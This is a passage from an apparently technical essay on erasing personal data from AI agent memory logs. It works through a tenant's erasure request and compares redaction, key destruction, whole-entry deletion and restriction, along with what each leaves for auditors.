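Other details in the log help narrow down what the erased memory was. The text span shows that the erased sentence was 66 characters long, so a guesser can rule out sentences of any other length. The ranking record gives the memory a relevance of 0.60 to a report about a dead circuit, which suggests that it concerned electricity. Text spans therefore belong in the content store. The association needs the relevance score to explain the ranking, but it should delete the score once it no longer needs it for that purpose.

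The EDPB (2026) says in its blockchain guidelines that retention periods apply to identifiers as well as content. It describes changing the data outside the chain so that nobody can connect an entry with a person. The entry then loses its meaning but still helps to verify the others. For the association, this would mean using random tenant ids in the log and deleting the table row that links an id to a name.

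Mara is still a tenant, however, and the association needs that row for her other records. It could give her a new random id for each case, so that it can delete one link and keep the others. But an auditor would then need the lookup table to follow her records across cases, and could no longer connect a case to the others once the association deleted its row.

Exact times are harder to remove because they match entries in the booking system. The chained record could give only the date, while the content store held the exact time. Sequence numbers would still show the order of events. An auditor who needed to know whether a fact arrived minutes before a decision would have to check before the association erased the exact time.

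### A block list has to recognise what it blocks

After an erasure, the memory layer has to reject the deleted material if it turns up again. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026), a memory layer for agents, writes a tombstone with each fact's id, but not its text, before it deletes the fact from three internal stores. If two erasures give conflicting origins for the same fact, it stops before deleting anything and marks the receipt as failed. The erasure doesn't cover backups or copies on other machines.

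An id works well for a restored backup, where the old message comes back under its old id. It fails if a member of staff pastes Mara's message into a new note, because the note gets a new id. Catching that copy requires a list that can be matched against the note's content.

The association can't protect this list by destroying a random secret, because the memory layer has to compare each incoming sentence with the list, and anyone who can make that comparison can also test a guess. A hash made with a secret key prevents outsiders from testing guesses if only the list leaks. But the association has to keep the key as long as it keeps the list, so its own staff could still test "oxygen concentrator". The hash also won't match a copy with one changed comma. Embeddings would catch near copies, but they reveal more about the text.

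For Mara, the association should probably block by id and accept that a pasted copy could get through. The entry for msg-301 can expire once no backup or archive contains the original message. A content filter might be justified for a leaked password, where another copy could do serious harm and the owner can change the password.

### When the log is the memory

Separating content from records is harder in systems where the agent reads its memory from the log itself.

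dos Santos Filho (2026), in *ESAA-Conversational*, describes one that lets several coding agents continue each other's work. It copies the visible conversation word for word into an append-only file, then uses fixed rules to build summaries of the current state. This makes part of an erasure easy. If someone removes a message and rebuilds the state files, the message disappears from them without any model having to rewrite a summary. But agents also record decisions in their own words, as separate entries that may repeat the message.

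Version 1.1.0 has no redaction tool, so users have to remove sensitive messages by hand. It also has no hash chain, so users can't tell from the log whether entries have been changed or removed. *When Agents Need to Consolidate Memories* (2026), a later paper on the same system, reports a repair routine that rewrites the whole log without a backup when certain fields are missing. "Append-only" therefore describes how the program normally behaves, not a rule that the log can be used to verify.

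*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, which rebuilds everything an agent knows by replaying its log. The software saves each model answer under a hash of the full request and reuses it during replay. If someone erases a sentence that went into a later prompt, the rebuilt prompt has a different hash, and the software finds no saved answer for it. In strict mode, replay should then stop with an error. In permissive mode, the software calls the model again and stores the new answer, so the rebuilt history differs slightly from the original.

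ActiveGraph can also branch a run to test what would have happened under other settings. Each branch starts with a copy of the earlier events, so an erasure has to be applied to every branch. The copies keep their original event ids, so they are easy to find.

Other designs keep the log in Git, a system for tracking changes to files. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime in which the log is an agent's only memory of its sessions. When an operator retires an agent and later clears its data, L3M deletes the agent's mailbox and personal settings but keeps the log. Brady's Springdrift also keeps its memory files in Git and can send them to another server. Git identifies each saved version by a hash that covers its history, so removing an old sentence changes the identifier of every later version. Copies on other machines still contain the removed sentence.

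Such systems can use the split design if they are built for it. The log would contain references, and the software would show the model "content erased" wherever the text is missing. The operator would also have to erase later model outputs that repeated the text. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that deleting only the transcript leaves "the more convenient copies intact." After the erasure, the software can rebuild a usable memory, but not the exact memory the agent had before.

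*VCT* (2026), a system for verifiable chat transcripts, authenticates the current state of an account, including its conversations and their branches. It treats a deletion as a change to that state, not just another log entry. This suits a user who wants to check what the account contains now, but an auditor investigating a past decision would still need a separate history.

### Four erasure policies compared

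An operator can respond to an erasure request in four ways. The table assumes the split design, with a random secret in each commitment.

| Policy | What an auditor can still verify | What personal data remain |
|---|---|---|
| Delete whole entries | Other entries, if the operator keeps the deleted entries' hashes | Almost none in the log; copies in backups until they expire |
| Redact the content and keep the record | That the event happened, when, with which model and with what outcome | Ids, times and scores; content in backups until they expire |
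| Destroy the key | The same as after redaction | Ids, times and scores; encrypted content, unreadable unless a copy of the key survives |
| Keep under restriction | Everything, including the content | Everything, but few people can read it |

Deleting whole entries protects privacy best but leaves the least information for explaining what happened. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) says an operator has to keep the proofs for deleted entries or accept a point before which nobody can check the log's integrity. A cut-off point is acceptable when every entry before it has passed its retention period. It would be a poor way to handle Mara's request, because the association would lose older records about everyone else.

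Redaction and key destruction leave the same evidence in the live log, so the choice between them usually depends on backups. The EDPB warns that encryption weakens over time, so the association should delete the encrypted text where it can and rely on key destruction only for copies it can't delete.

Restriction keeps the evidence but doesn't erase anything, so it needs an end date. Chronicle offers a "legal hold" that blocks erasure during a dispute. An administrator can override the hold, and Chronicle logs the override. A hold prevents deletion but doesn't limit who can read the data, so it would give Mara only half of what restriction requires.

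These policies work best in sequence. The association restricts ext-88 while the complaint is open, destroys the text and its key when the complaint ends, and deletes the remaining record when nobody can still contest the decision.

### Mara's log before and after

Three event types cover these steps:

| Event type | Fields | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment opened | Record id and item; who received the text and secret; purpose; whether they matched | Who has checked this content, or can still prove it? |
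| Content erased | Record id and item; request or retention rule; whether text, secret and key are gone; remaining copies and their expiry dates; who approved it | Why is this content missing? |
| Block added or lifted | Id of the blocked source; request id; expiry date; reason for lifting it | What must the memory layer refuse, and until when? |

Suppose the association used the split design from the start. Here is ext-88 on either side of the erasure:

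| Part of the log | 31 August | 8 September |
|---|---|---|
| Chained record of 3 March | Call ext-88; source msg-301; extraction model 4.1; prompt version 7; commitments (a) c71e… and (b) 08d4…; call succeeded | Unchanged |
| Stored content for (a) | "Mara uses an oxygen concentrator at home"; text span; secret | Gone |
| Stored content for (b) | "Mara works nights"; text span; secret | Unchanged |
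| Chained record of 1 September, 10:15 | None yet | Commitment opened: ext-88 (a); text and secret given to Mara at her request; matched |
| Chained record of 1 September, 10:40 | None yet | Content erased: ext-88 (a); request er-6; text, secret and key destroyed; key backups expire on 8 September; approved by the data protection officer |

The association also removes the sentence from her complaint, c-19, which is in an ordinary file outside the chain.

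The erasure affects the four checks on decision d-518 differently. The last column shows what would have happened if the fact about the concentrator had been in the agent's prompt on 10 June.

| Check | Before erasure | After erasure | After erasure, if the fact had been in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading back the prompt | Works | Works | Partly: one item is missing |
| Recomputing the ranking | Works | Partly: the totals, but not the concentrator's relevance | Partly, for the same reason |
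| Re-running the model on the same input | Works | Works | Fails |
| Re-running it with one memory added or removed | Works | Fails, unless Mara supplies the text | Fails, unless Mara supplies the text |

The first and third checks can still be done in full because the search left the concentrator out of the prompt, and the association erased nothing that was in the prompt. The second check can only be done in part. Nobody can recalculate the relevance of 0.60 without the erased sentence, but an auditor can still add the logged values and confirm that the fact came third.

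If the agent had read the fact and ignored it, the same erasure would have removed the most important part of the prompt. The association should therefore finish its re-runs before it erases anything and log how often the model chose each queue. Those counts contain no health details, so the association can keep them with the decision record. But nobody can repeat the test that produced them without Mara's copy of the sentence.
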